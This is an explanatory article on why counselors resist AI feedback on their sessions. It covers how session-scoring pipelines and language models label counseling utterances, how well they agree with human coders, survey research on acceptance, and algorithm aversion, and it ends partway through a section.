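# Why counselors resist AI feedback on their work: trust, professional identity and fear of misuse

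## What AI feedback to counselors is and how it is produced

AI feedback to counselors is an assessment of their work, or advice on it, from software trained on data. Here, "counselor" means anyone whose job is to help people by talking with them, including psychotherapists, crisis-line workers and trainees. The software takes the recording or chat log of a session and returns scores, written comments and sometimes a sentence the counselor could have said instead. Some tools do this during the session. Many counselors hesitate to use such tools or act on the results. Whether that hesitation is reasonable depends a good deal on how the scores are produced and how often they are wrong.

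### Why counselors seldom get feedback on real sessions

Quality control in counseling relies mostly on supervision, in which a more experienced practitioner regularly reviews a counselor's cases and skills. But supervisors are rarely present at the sessions they review. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in a Kenyan program where trained young adults lead support groups in secondary schools. Each supervisor oversees about ten group leaders and meets them weekly for about an hour. They rely on the group leader's own account and any available notes, so a leader who rushes through a discussion without noticing won't bring it up. Supervisors sometimes ask for a recording, but they don't have time to listen to whole sessions and rate them.

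Researchers have a stricter method called behavioral coding. A trained coder goes through the recording and assigns every statement to a category. The counts measure fidelity, or how closely the session followed its treatment method. Most of this work concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps clients find their own reasons to make a change, such as drinking less. The counselor asks open questions and reflects back what the client says, so that the client makes the arguments for change.

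Coding sessions is slow. *Automated evaluation of psychotherapy skills using speech and language technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports that a coder needs about three months of training and then up to two hours to code a 20-minute session. At that rate, a 50-minute session takes up to five hours. Coding 253 chats from the Dutch suicide-prevention line 113 for research took four months, according to *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024). Coding therefore stayed in research projects, although practice with feedback builds lasting skill, as *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* (Magill, Mastroleo and Martino, 2022) points out. In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* (2026), the psychologist Zac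 Imel says of session evaluation, "It's slow, it's unreliable, it rarely gets used." Imel has an interest in the matter because he co-founded Lyssn, a company that develops software for this purpose, but the coding times support his claim that evaluation is slow.

### From recording to session score

Flemotomos and colleagues ran a complete scoring pipeline on 5,097 recordings from a university counseling center between 2017 and 2020. Newer components have since replaced most of its parts, but current systems follow much the same steps.

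The counselor and client first consent to being recorded. At the university center, two microphones hung from the ceiling, one aimed at the therapist's usual seat. A program removes silence and background noise. Speech recognition then transcribes the speech, and a separate program divides the recording by speaker, a step called diarization. Another program identifies which speaker is the counselor by comparing each speaker's vocabulary with typical counselor and client language.

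Each of these steps introduces errors. The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In the Kenyan program, where speakers mix English, Kiswahili and the slang Sheng, the rate was 34%. On recordings of primary-care visits, *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports 45%, probably an overestimate, since the reference transcripts contained notes on noises and placeholders for names. These figures overstate the problem, because one wrong Kiswahili suffix makes a whole word count as wrong, and many errors in the university recordings were in words like "uh-huh".

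Confusing the speakers does more harm, because the client's sentences then count toward the counselor's score. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026) gives three reasons why speakers are hard to tell apart in therapy: they mirror each other's emotion, they interject short acknowledgments, and emotional speech changes their voices. When the speakers were well separated, the program in the primary-care study identified their roles with 95% accuracy. In seven of the university center's test sessions, the separation failed, attributing about 42% of speech on average to the wrong person, and the role assignment failed too.

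The designers therefore built in checks, and the software issued no report if a recording lasted under a minute or over five hours, if less than a quarter of it was speech, if the average stretch of speech ran longer than 20 seconds, or if one person appeared to speak less than a tenth of the time. About one in six recordings (829 of 5,097) failed these checks, and the counselor saw an error message. Some of these recordings had been started by mistake and did not capture a session.

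The software next cuts the transcript into utterances, each a single complete thought, and gives every counselor utterance a label. The standard coding manual for motivational interviewing has 19 labels for counselors. A handful of them carry most of the feedback:

| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Invites the client to elaborate | "Tell me about your family." |
| Closed question | Asks for a yes, a no or a brief fact | "How often did you go to that bar?" |
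| Simple reflection | Restates what the client said | To "The court sent me here": "That's why you're here." |
| Complex reflection | Adds a meaning the client left unspoken | To the same remark: "This wasn't your choice to be here." |
| Advice with permission | Asks before advising | "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" |
| Advice without permission | Advises unasked | "I recommend that you attend 90 meetings in 90 days." |

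From the labels to the session scores is plain arithmetic. Take a session with 12 questions, 8 of them open, and 9 reflections, 3 of them complex:

- Reflection-to-question ratio: 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75
- Open questions: 8 ÷ 12 = 67%
- Complex reflections: 3 ÷ 9 = 33%

The counselor asked more than she reflected, most of her questions were open, and two out of three reflections stayed close to the client's literal words. A supervisor would probably tell her to turn some questions into reflections. Suppose the software mislabels the three complex reflections as closed questions, an easy mistake when a tentative "this wasn't your choice?" is said with a rising voice. With three of the 21 labels wrong, the session has 15 questions and 6 reflections, and a decent session looks poor on every measure. The ratio of reflections to questions drops to 0.40, the share of open questions to 53%, and the share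 of complex reflections to zero.

In addition to the counts, most systems rate the whole session on qualities such as empathy or collaboration, usually from 1 to 5. The report at the university center combined six measures into a fidelity score of up to 12 points, with one point per measure for basic proficiency and two for advanced. Therapists in an earlier user study had found the report easy to understand. It also showed the transcript on a timeline, with the audio and a label for each utterance. The designers merged simple and complex reflections on the timeline because the software confused the two too often, but they kept the percentage of complex reflections in the summary, even though it depends on the same distinction.

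### What language models add

Labeling used to require a classifier trained on thousands of hand-coded utterances, but a large language model can label utterances from written instructions. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 include a list of labels, each with a one-sentence definition. A clinic with no engineers and no coded sessions of its own can set up a similar system.

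The larger change for the counselor is that the output now includes prose. The prompt in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) requires the model to justify its empathy rating in at most 70 words and cite elements of the utterance. The Kenyan tool, shamiriAI, sends Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript, measurements of pace and voice, and the scoring rules. The model returns ratings from 1 to 7 in six areas, a list of strengths, points to improve with evidence from the transcript, and topics for the next supervision meeting.

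*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the work between two models. One scores the session, and the other receives the transcript and the finished scores, then writes an explanation and recommendations for each criterion. The explanation is therefore a justification written after the scoring. It may be apt and may help the counselor learn, but it doesn't show how the first model arrived at a 2 instead of a 4, and it will read just as smoothly when the score is wrong.

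Models can also rewrite what the counselor said. For example, a model might suggest replacing "How often did you go to that bar?" with the open-ended question "What did those evenings at the bar give you?" Practice tools combine such rewrites with comments. The tool in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) sorts its feedback on eight skills into strong uses and areas needing improvement.

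### Feedback on skill, recommendations about a client, live suggestions

All the feedback described so far judges the counselor's skill after a session. The counselor has time to think about it but can no longer change the session, and a wrong score harms the counselor's learning or standing before it harms any client.

Other software assesses the client and does not openly review the counselor's skill. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), a model and four experts rated 100 chat histories from the German youth crisis service krisenchat on 16 items of a suicide-risk scale. A counselor who receives such a score has usually formed her own view of the danger already, which the score either confirms or contradicts. The stakes are higher than with feedback on skill, because a falsely reassuring score can leave someone in danger.

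Live suggestion tools propose replies or next steps during the conversation. *The Therabot Is In* (2026), a column of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), gives examples such as prompts to show more empathy or to ask about something the client has just said. The counselor has seconds to decide whether to follow a suggestion while the client waits, and if she uses a suggested reply, she is speaking the tool's words to the client.

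The column summarizes a framework by Imel and colleagues that separates AI that evaluates therapists from AI that assists them. It classifies some real-time feedback as evaluation, so the two categories overlap. For example, telling a counselor during a session that their last four questions were closed both evaluates and assists them. The distinction is still useful because a counselor can reasonably welcome a private score at the end of the week but refuse AI-drafted sentences during a crisis chat. Survey questions about "AI in counseling" combine the two.

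### How well the scores match human coders

Raw agreement, the share of messages that two coders label the same way, is misleading here. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) had two certified practitioners and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 label the same 72 messages. The model agreed with the first practitioner about complex reflections on 68 of them, or 94%, but it never used the "complex reflection" label, which the practitioner had used four times. Researchers therefore prefer kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

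| Technique | Human with human | GPT-4.1 with first human | GPT-4.1 with second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmation | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open question | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed question | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflection | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflection | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sample is only two Spanish-language practice sessions in which a chatbot played the adolescent, and the rows on reflections rest on two to four cases per coder. Still, the results fit an old pattern in which humans and software both recognize what shows in the wording, such as an open question, but have difficulty with anything that depends on guessing the client's meaning. Human coders at the university center also agreed almost perfectly on how many open questions a session contained (0.95 on a similar scale) and poorly on simple reflections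 (0.27). Nobody can say how accurate software is on simple reflections when the people who supply the right answers disagree this much.

Agreement is higher when the categories are coarser. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.68 when comparing GPT-4o with four human annotators, but with all reflections in one category and all questions in another. Labels that coarse would be enough to calculate the 0.75 in the worked example, but not either of its percentages.

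Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other on the scoring of whole sessions. Both use the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give the same sessions the same scores and falls toward 0 when they do not. Kamaleddin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between their scoring model and the human consensus for motivational interviewing, and 0.93 for cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought and behavior. Lilan and colleagues found correlations between −0.06 and 0.20.

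Much of the gap comes from differences in the sessions being rated. Kamaleddin and colleagues had human raters score ten selected transcripts per method. Only three of the 16 raters were clinicians; the others came from an online panel. The study's synthetic counselors were language models instructed to act as novices, intermediates or experts, and their motivational interviewing sessions averaged 1.2, 1.8 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, differences wide enough to see easily. The Kenyan recordings came from 52 real group sessions in noisy classrooms and halls, and the human raters put nearly all of them near the top of the seven-point scale. When sessions barely differ, even small disagreements eliminate the correlation. The Kenyan tool reached 0.69 to 0.76 in three of the six areas on a statistic less sensitive to such bunching, above the 0.42 to 0.60 between the human raters.

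That defense does not cover the scores for whether the group leader had delivered the required content, where shamiriAI averaged 3.2 and the human raters 6.1. Lilan and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording of the prompt and scoring rules and plan to correct it, but a group leader who received a 3 from the tool when two supervisors gave a 6 would have good reason to object. The tool was also inconsistent, with agreement between three runs on the same sessions at only 0.44 to 0.74, depending on the area.

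Results on cognitive behavioral therapy fall in between. The scoring model in *TherapyGym* (2026) correlates at 0.56 with human raters across 11 skills. This is close to the reliability of 0.59 that human raters achieved in the original study of the scale, although these are different statistics. The therapists in the scored dialogues were also chatbots. This weakness is common, since recent studies with language models mostly score synthetic, role-played or machine-generated conversations, according to *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026). The system in that paper instead assesses therapists who treat real patients with psychosis.

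GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the figures may well understate what a tool built today could do. But a stronger model cannot restore words that the microphone missed, and a correct label doesn't show whether the counselor did well. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training* (2026) makes this second point about crisis calls, where software can detect that a counselor assessed the risk of suicide, but this doesn't show that the assessment was adequate.

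### Resistance and appropriate reliance

Resistance is unwillingness at any of four steps: allowing the tool to analyze sessions, reading its output, believing it, and acting on it. The counselor from the worked example might decline to ask her client for consent to record. She might record but never open the report. She might read that only 33% of her reflections were complex and conclude that the software had miscounted. Or she might accept the figure but change nothing, because she thinks simple reflections suit her clients. Each kind of resistance has different causes and calls for a different remedy. Explaining the score better, for example, won't help if the counselor never opens the report. A survey about future use measures little beyond the first step.

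Different people can also handle different steps. In Kenya, the group leaders never saw the AI reports. Supervisors read them and passed on what they found useful, so a skeptical supervisor could stop the feedback before the group leader had a chance to resist it.

The last two steps are progress only when the feedback is right. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A facilitator who remembers making several complex reflections would have good reason to disbelieve feedback from GPT-4.1 that her session contained none. She would probably be making a mistake if she also rejected its count of her open questions.

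A counselor's acceptance rate doesn't show whether she can tell sound AI comments from bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 comments are sound. One counselor accepts them all, including the 20 bad ones, so she decides correctly 80 times. A second accepts 80 at random. On average she accepts 16 bad comments and rejects 16 sound ones, so she decides correctly 68 times. A third accepts exactly the 80 sound comments and is right every time. The second and third have the same acceptance rate, but the second does worse than even the counselor who accepted everything, because rejecting comments doesn't help if she can't tell which are bad. To tell these counselors apart, researchers need an independent judgment of which comments were sound. That judgment is hard to obtain for simple reflections, on which two certified practitioners agreed at 0.25.

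## What predicts whether counselors intend to use it

Most research on resistance uses questionnaires. Students or practicing counselors read a description of a tool, rate it on a few dozen statements and indicate whether they intend to use it. Their answers are mainly about the first step, whether to accept a tool at all. They are also the largest set of quantitative data on the subject, and one result, that trust in a tool has no effect on the intention to use it, is easy to misread.

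### Two models of technology acceptance

Nearly all of these questionnaires are based on two models from research on workplace software. Fred Davis, an information-systems researcher, published one of them, the Technology Acceptance Model, in 1989. Its two central variables are perceived usefulness, the belief that a tool would improve one's work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that it would take little effort to use. Both influence a person's attitude toward the tool, which in turn influences whether they use it. A counselor who expects to learn nothing from a count of her reflections will probably ignore the report, even if it is clearly laid out.

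In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues published the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. They combined eight earlier models, including Davis's own and a theory of how innovations spread, according to *Extending the UTAUT model to explore the acceptance and use*. UTAUT keeps usefulness and ease of use but calls them "performance expectancy" and "effort expectancy". It adds social influence, the user's belief that people who matter to her think she should use the tool, and facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support. In the model, beliefs lead to an intention to use the tool, which then leads to use.

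Researchers often add variables of their own. Kleine, Kokje and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, added trust, anxiety about AI, privacy concerns and knowledge of AI. Their respondents rated several statements for most variables, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Variable | Sample statement |
|---|---|
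| Perceived usefulness | "Using the AI tool would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly" |
| Perceived ease of use | "My interaction with the AI tool will be clear and understandable" |
| Social influence | People important to me will think I should use it (shortened) |
| Trust | "The AI tool will provide access to sincere and genuine feedback" |
| AI anxiety | "I feel apprehensive about using the AI tool" |
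| Intention to use | "I intend to use the AI tool in my future job as a psychotherapist" |

The survey's statement about speed was written for office software and doesn't suit feedback on therapy. A report on last week's session takes time to read and does not make a therapist faster, so a respondent could think the tool valuable and still disagree with the statement.

A regression then links the variables to intention:

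intention = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × ease of use + β₃ × social influence + β₄ × trust + β₅ × anxiety + … + error

Each β shows how much intention differs when one variable differs and the others are equal. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread, so that they can compare variables. A β of .51 for usefulness means that if two respondents differ by one standard deviation on usefulness and match on the other variables, their intentions differ by about half a standard deviation. Kleine and colleagues used structural equation modeling, which estimates several regressions at once and corrects for noise in the answers.

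### A feedback tool and a mood tool

Kleine and colleagues collected their data between October 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. The 206 respondents were psychology students and psychotherapists in training, mostly from Germany, Britain and the United States. Their average age was 28, and four out of five were women. Respondents looked at slides about two tools but did not try either.

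The feedback tool was modeled on an existing program that scores recorded sessions of motivational interviewing. The other tool calculates a mood score from voice samples that clients record on their phones. Respondents read that therapists might use the score to decide whom to treat first when they could not treat everyone.

Mean intention to use the feedback tool was 2.9, just under the midpoint of the scale, and mean intention to use the mood tool was 2.4. The table gives each variable's plain correlation with intention and its β in the full model. Values in parentheses are not significantly different from zero.

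| Variable | Feedback tool: correlation | Feedback tool: β | Mood tool: correlation | Mood tool: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | .70 | .51 | .73 | .28 |
| Social influence | .67 | .32 | .78 | .50 |
| Trust | .66 | (.04) | .72 | (.17) |
| Perceived ease of use | .49 | (.03) | .23 | −.18 |
| AI anxiety | −.32 | −.18 | −.41 | −.21 |
| Knowledge of AI | .22 | .12 | (.11) | (.00) |

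Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention to use the feedback tool. Each additional point on the usefulness scale was associated with about 0.6 of a point more on intention. For the mood tool, the opinion of others was a stronger predictor than usefulness. Kleine and colleagues suggest that students rely on the expectations of peers and future employers because they have yet to form a professional identity. That would explain why social influence mattered so much for both tools, but it may not matter as much to a therapist with 20 years in practice.

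The negative coefficient for ease of use is odd, because people who thought the mood tool easy to use were somewhat more willing to use it. The relationship turns negative only after the model accounts for the other variables, several of which overlap with ease of use. Kleine and colleagues think respondents may distrust a simple device for something as complicated as judging how ill a client is. That is possible, but the overlap may also explain the negative sign, so this result is not a good reason to make a tool harder to use.

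### Why trust has no effect of its own

Trust correlates with intention almost as strongly as usefulness does (.66 against .70), but its regression coefficient (β) is only .04. Overlap between predictors usually explains such a drop. Respondents who trusted the feedback tool also tended to find it useful (a correlation of .68) and to expect others to approve of it (.57). The coefficient measures only the part of trust's relationship with intention that the other predictors can't account for, which was small here.

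It is also uncertain how much trust and usefulness each contribute to predicting intention. An ordinary regression based on the published correlations, with only usefulness, ease of use, social influence, trust and anxiety as predictors, gives a β of about .16 for trust and .36 for usefulness. Kleine and colleagues' model, which corrects for noise and includes additional variables, gives .04 and .51. The sum of the two coefficients is nearly the same in both analyses. In the published model, the 95% confidence interval for trust runs from −.19 to .27, so a modest effect remains possible.

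The model may also understate the effect of trust, because it contains a direct path from trust to intention but no path from trust through usefulness. Suppose a trainee learns that the software tends to miss complex reflections. She trusts the report less, so she expects to learn less from it and no longer wants it. Her change of mind began with a loss of trust, but it would be counted in the model as an effect of usefulness. The β for trust captures only the difference between two people who find the tool equally useful but trust it to different degrees. Such pairs are unusual, since few people see much use in scores they don't believe.

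Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, surveyed 201 psychology professionals and trainees in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) about generative AI such as ChatGPT. In their model, social influence had an indirect effect of .42 on intention to use AI, through perceived usefulness. Its direct effect was .21 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so looking at the direct effect alone could have suggested that colleagues' opinions didn't matter. Nobody has run the same test for trust in a feedback tool.

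In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees*, Roca (2026) gave a longer UTAUT questionnaire to 357 psychology students at a Spanish university and found further evidence of overlap. Answers about trust, usefulness, social influence and enjoyment varied together and formed a single factor. Students seemed to have one general feeling about AI that shaped their answers on all four topics.

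Another explanation Kleine and colleagues give for their result is that people can't judge a tool's trustworthiness before using it, so they rely on gut feeling, which the anxiety items capture better. The trust items support this reading. Respondents rated whether the tool would give "sincere and genuine" feedback and act in their best interest, which are odd questions about software. Neither question is about accuracy, so the study didn't measure the kind of trust a counselor lacks when she doubts a tool's count that only 33% of her reflections were complex.

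Among students who had only seen slides, trust in a tool's good intentions did not clearly predict willingness to use it once the model included usefulness and the other variables. This narrow finding doesn't mean developers can neglect accuracy. The NHS survey left trust out of its statistical model, but 36 of the 146 people who gave reasons for not using generative AI mentioned lack of trust, and 28 of them pointed to wrong or invented output.

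### Practicing psychologists and the role of curiosity

*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a national survey run with the Swedish Psychological Association in January and February 2026. The 1,077 respondents included licensed psychologists, interns and students, and their average age was 45.5. About 30% (302 of 990) used generative AI at work daily or weekly, while more than a third had never done so. Those who used it did so mostly to look up information, learn and check facts.

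After accounting for age, gender and private use of generative AI, Vernmark and Andersson found that the UTAUT variables explained a further 39% of the variance in respondents' intention to use it professionally. Curiosity was the strongest predictor (β = .44), followed by performance expectancy (β = .32).

Curiosity ranked first here, though it is not among the original UTAUT variables. This suggests that a clinic may need to do more than show its counselors that feedback improves their work, because incurious counselors may never look at the evidence. Curious ones may try a tool before they have any view of its usefulness. But causation could also run the other way, with people growing curious about chatbots because they already enjoy using them. Private and professional use were closely related (.62).

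Usefulness was again the strongest predictor in the NHS survey, with a β of .67 to .69 depending on the version of the model. The first version explained 78% of the variance in intention, which is suspiciously high for a psychological survey. Usefulness and intention scored .88 on an index where 1 means that two scales can't be told apart, so part of the apparent prediction is probably respondents giving the same opinion on both scales.

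Both surveys concern general-purpose chatbots, which help psychologists write or look things up but do not assess their work. For *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies* (2025), Cecil, Kleine and colleagues asked 392 German and American practitioners in 2023 about different kinds of tools. Intention to use was highest for software that handles administration (3.70 out of 5). Software that examines practitioners' conversations and gives them feedback on their work came next (3.13), followed by treatment support (2.96) and diagnosis (2.78), although the gap between feedback and treatment support was too small to count as a clear difference.

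Few of the people surveyed knew that feedback tools existed. When Cecil and colleagues asked for examples of AI in mental health care, only six people gave one, and 93% of the sample had never used any AI in clinical practice. By July 2026, 54.6% of 766 mental health professionals surveyed in 30 countries used generative AI in their psychotherapy work, according to ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026). The samples and questions differ, but the change is too large for those differences alone to explain. The intentions measured in 2022 and 2023 came from people with almost no experience of AI at work, so they may be a poor guide to what counselors intend today.

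### Groups behind the averages

An average intention of 2.9 could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that some are enthusiastic and others opposed. Armagan-Bogatekin (2026), in *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students*, tried to find out which with latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The study reanalyzes Kleine and colleagues' data, so it can't confirm the original results. It includes 286 participants, including many whom the first analysis left out for incomplete answers.

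Armagan-Bogatekin sorted the respondents six times, once for each topic:

| Topic | Groups and their share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of the feedback tool | Favorable 66%, skeptical 20.4%, mixed or moderate 13.6% |
| General attitude to AI | Mixed low to moderate 41.9%, moderate throughout 37.3%, negative 12%, ambivalent 8.8% |
| Readiness for AI | Moderate 47.4%, mixed or lower 42.9%, high 9.7% |
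| Anxiety about one's job | Moderate 44.9%, high 37.4%, lower 17.6% |
| Anxiety about learning to use AI | Moderate 38.1%, low 25.5%, high on some items only 19.9%, high 16.4% |
| Concern about AI risk and autonomy | Moderate 45.8%, higher 42.4%, low or mixed 11.8% |

The two-thirds counted as favorable should be heavily discounted. Armagan-Bogatekin replaced every missing answer with a 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale. Kleine and colleagues counted only 208 people who had answered the questions about intention, so up to 78 of the 286 in the analysis may have been given midpoint scores for intention without having answered those questions. The original paper's average of 2.9 is also hard to reconcile with a large majority firmly intending to use the tool. Armagan-Bogatekin's label for the biggest group, "Moderate Acceptance/Enthusiastic Adopters", is itself inconsistent, and "not opposed"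 would probably be a safer description.

A fifth of the sample was skeptical of the feedback tool, while 37.4% had high anxiety about their jobs. Because the six analyses were separate, they can't show which anxious people were also skeptical. But even if every skeptic was highly anxious, 17% of the sample would be highly anxious without being skeptical. So at least some trainees worry about what AI will do to the profession but are open to a particular tool. A clinic that treats every worried trainee as an opponent of the tool would misjudge them.

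### Age, rank and gender

There is only weak evidence that older staff are less willing to use it, though managers often assume so. Kleine and colleagues found no effect of age on intention (β = −.01), but they had few older respondents to test this with. *Perceived Usefulness of Digital Assistance Systems Among Psychology Students and Psychotherapists* (Oberthaler, Röhrig and colleagues, 2026) reports a small negative correlation between age and perceived usefulness (−.13 to −.14) in a German sample of 317 people aged 18 to 69.

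Their study is more informative about professional rank because they tried to change people's minds. Participants rated the usefulness of a digital assistant for therapists before and after watching a seven-minute video about it. The assistant helps with planning, documentation and tracking a client's progress, and it suggests interventions.

| Group | Number | Before the video | After the video |
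|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 262 | 3.88 | 4.09 |
| Trainee therapists | 15 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Licensed therapists | 37 | 3.32 | 3.38 |

The licensed therapists started lower than the students and barely changed. They may have had better grounds for their opinion, since students have no real caseload on which to imagine the assistant failing. But the therapists averaged 45 years old and the students 23, so age could also explain the difference. The study had no comparison group that saw a different video or none. People who answer the same questions minutes apart, before and after a promotional explanation, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. One of the study's listed affiliations is iptas, the company whose system the video showed.

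People with more work-related stress saw slightly more use in the assistant (a correlation of about .15), although Oberthaler and colleagues had predicted the opposite. This result may not carry over to feedback tools, because an assistant that takes over documentation could reduce a counselor's workload, while a feedback tool gives a tired counselor more to read.

Gender differences are small and inconsistent. Kleine and colleagues found none in intention to use AI. In Roca's sample, women were about half a standard deviation more anxious about AI than men but equally willing to use it. Cecil and colleagues found higher intentions among men, and their test statistic implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect size they print, 3.45 standard deviations, can't be right. In the same study, psychiatrists were more willing to use AI than psychotherapists or clinical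 psychologists.

A very large Nigerian survey doesn't provide sound evidence about rank or gender. In *Artificial intelligence application in counselling practices*, Ofem, Anake and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from some 5,400 university counselors and concluded that acceptance of AI was high, with men and professors ahead. But average agreement with the statements on acceptance was about 2.3 on a four-point scale, below the midpoint of 2.5. Ofem and colleagues called it high because it was significantly above zero, a score that no respondent could have given. Some of the coefficients for men and women are also swapped between the text and the tables. Among professors, greater acceptance went with slightly less use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

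How people relate to technology may predict their willingness to use AI better than age or gender does. Cecil and colleagues found that people who enjoy exploring technical systems were more willing to use AI tools of every kind. In Germany, Wagner and Schwind's *Investigating psychotherapists’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) found that about two in five licensed psychotherapists did not consider themselves technically inclined. Those therapists thought AI was most promising for predicting relapse, while their more technical colleagues thought first of diagnosis. The two groups would probably disagree about how useful the same tool is because they want different things from it.

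### From intention to use

All of these studies rely on self-reports, usually collected at a single point in time. Someone who dislikes AI can rate every statement low, which produces strong correlations among usefulness, trust and intention even if none of them causes another. Current users may also rate a tool as useful to justify their habit. Only Oberthaler and colleagues measured anything twice, and they measured usefulness, not intention.

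The samples overrepresent people interested in the topic. In Kleine and colleagues' study, 154 of the 362 people who began the questionnaire left before answering the questions about intention, as did 227 of 670 in Cecil and colleagues' study. Pye and colleagues recruited through social media, conferences and personal contacts, and suspect they reached early adopters. If the least interested counselors never start a survey on AI or give up halfway, the published averages overstate willingness, though the effect on the coefficients is harder to guess.

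Slides also leave out the hardest parts of feedback, such as when counselors read that they interrupted a grieving client or have to decide whether the software is wrong. The students only imagined a report on some future therapist's session. Their intention to use the tool may fall after they receive a report on their own work, or rise if the report is less harsh and more accurate than they expected.

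The NHS survey shows roughly how far intention and behavior can differ. Respondents rated their intention to use generative AI in clinical work, assuming they had access and permission, at 3.42 on average, well above the midpoint. Yet 61% rarely or never used it in their clinical role. The same model explained 78% of the variance in intention but 45% of the variance in use, and the second figure is based on respondents' own estimates of how often they used it. Records of use are needed to show how counselors behave once a tool is running, for example when a crisis line gives them live suggestions.

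Much of the gap probably has external causes. UTAUT's "facilitating conditions" variable covers outside help and obstacles, but Pye and colleagues had to drop it because the answers about the organization did not fit with those about personal skill. In the open questions, 31 people gave reasons such as employer policy, missing guidance or lack of access. Even more people, 70, raised confidentiality and other ethical worries, although privacy concerns had no effect of their own in Kleine and colleagues' model. The sample item from that study concerned the respondent's personal information, whereas therapists are likely to worry first about the client's.

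In *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* (2026), Cecil, Schaffernak and colleagues report more of these obstacles from focus groups with 19 therapists and 13 patients about AI in treatment. Participants brought up who would pay, whether institutions had the resources, and how well a tool would fit a given school of therapy. A counselor can find a feedback tool useful and intend to use it, but never do so because her clinic won't pay for it or forbids recording.

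## Whether the AI label itself lowers acceptance

A counselor may ignore an AI report because a machine wrote it, or because she expects it to be poor. Surveys can't separate these reasons, since anyone who imagines an AI tool also imagines how good it is, but an experiment can. Researchers take one comment, such as "Only three of your nine reflections added meaning," and tell a random half of the counselors that a supervisor wrote it and the other half that software did. Both halves read the same words, so any systematic difference in how they rate the comment or act on it comes from the label.

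This design can't show whether AI feedback is any good, because the content never changes. To measure that too, researchers need some feedback written by software and some written by people, with each kind randomly labeled as AI or human. They can then measure the effect of the content by comparing groups that saw the same label but had different writers, and the effect of the label by comparing groups that had the same writer but saw different labels. Comparing openly AI-written feedback with openly human-written feedback mixes the two effects.

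### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The two best-known findings on machine advice seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true results next to a statistical model's predictions, their own, or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

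The model's predictions were clearly better than the participants', correlating with the students' results at .53 compared with .16. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, confidence in the model dropped from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale after people saw it make mistakes. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

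In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), *Algorithm appreciation*, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The measure was the weight they gave the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked 202 participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Participants moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. The pattern was the same for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected, on average, that participants would rely more on advice from other people.

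The findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. In the 2015 studies, too, people without that experience preferred the model or were indifferent, and the aversion came after they saw it make mistakes. A counselor was in the room and can compare the report with her own memory of the session, so she will notice some errors in the first week.

Several other conditions matter:

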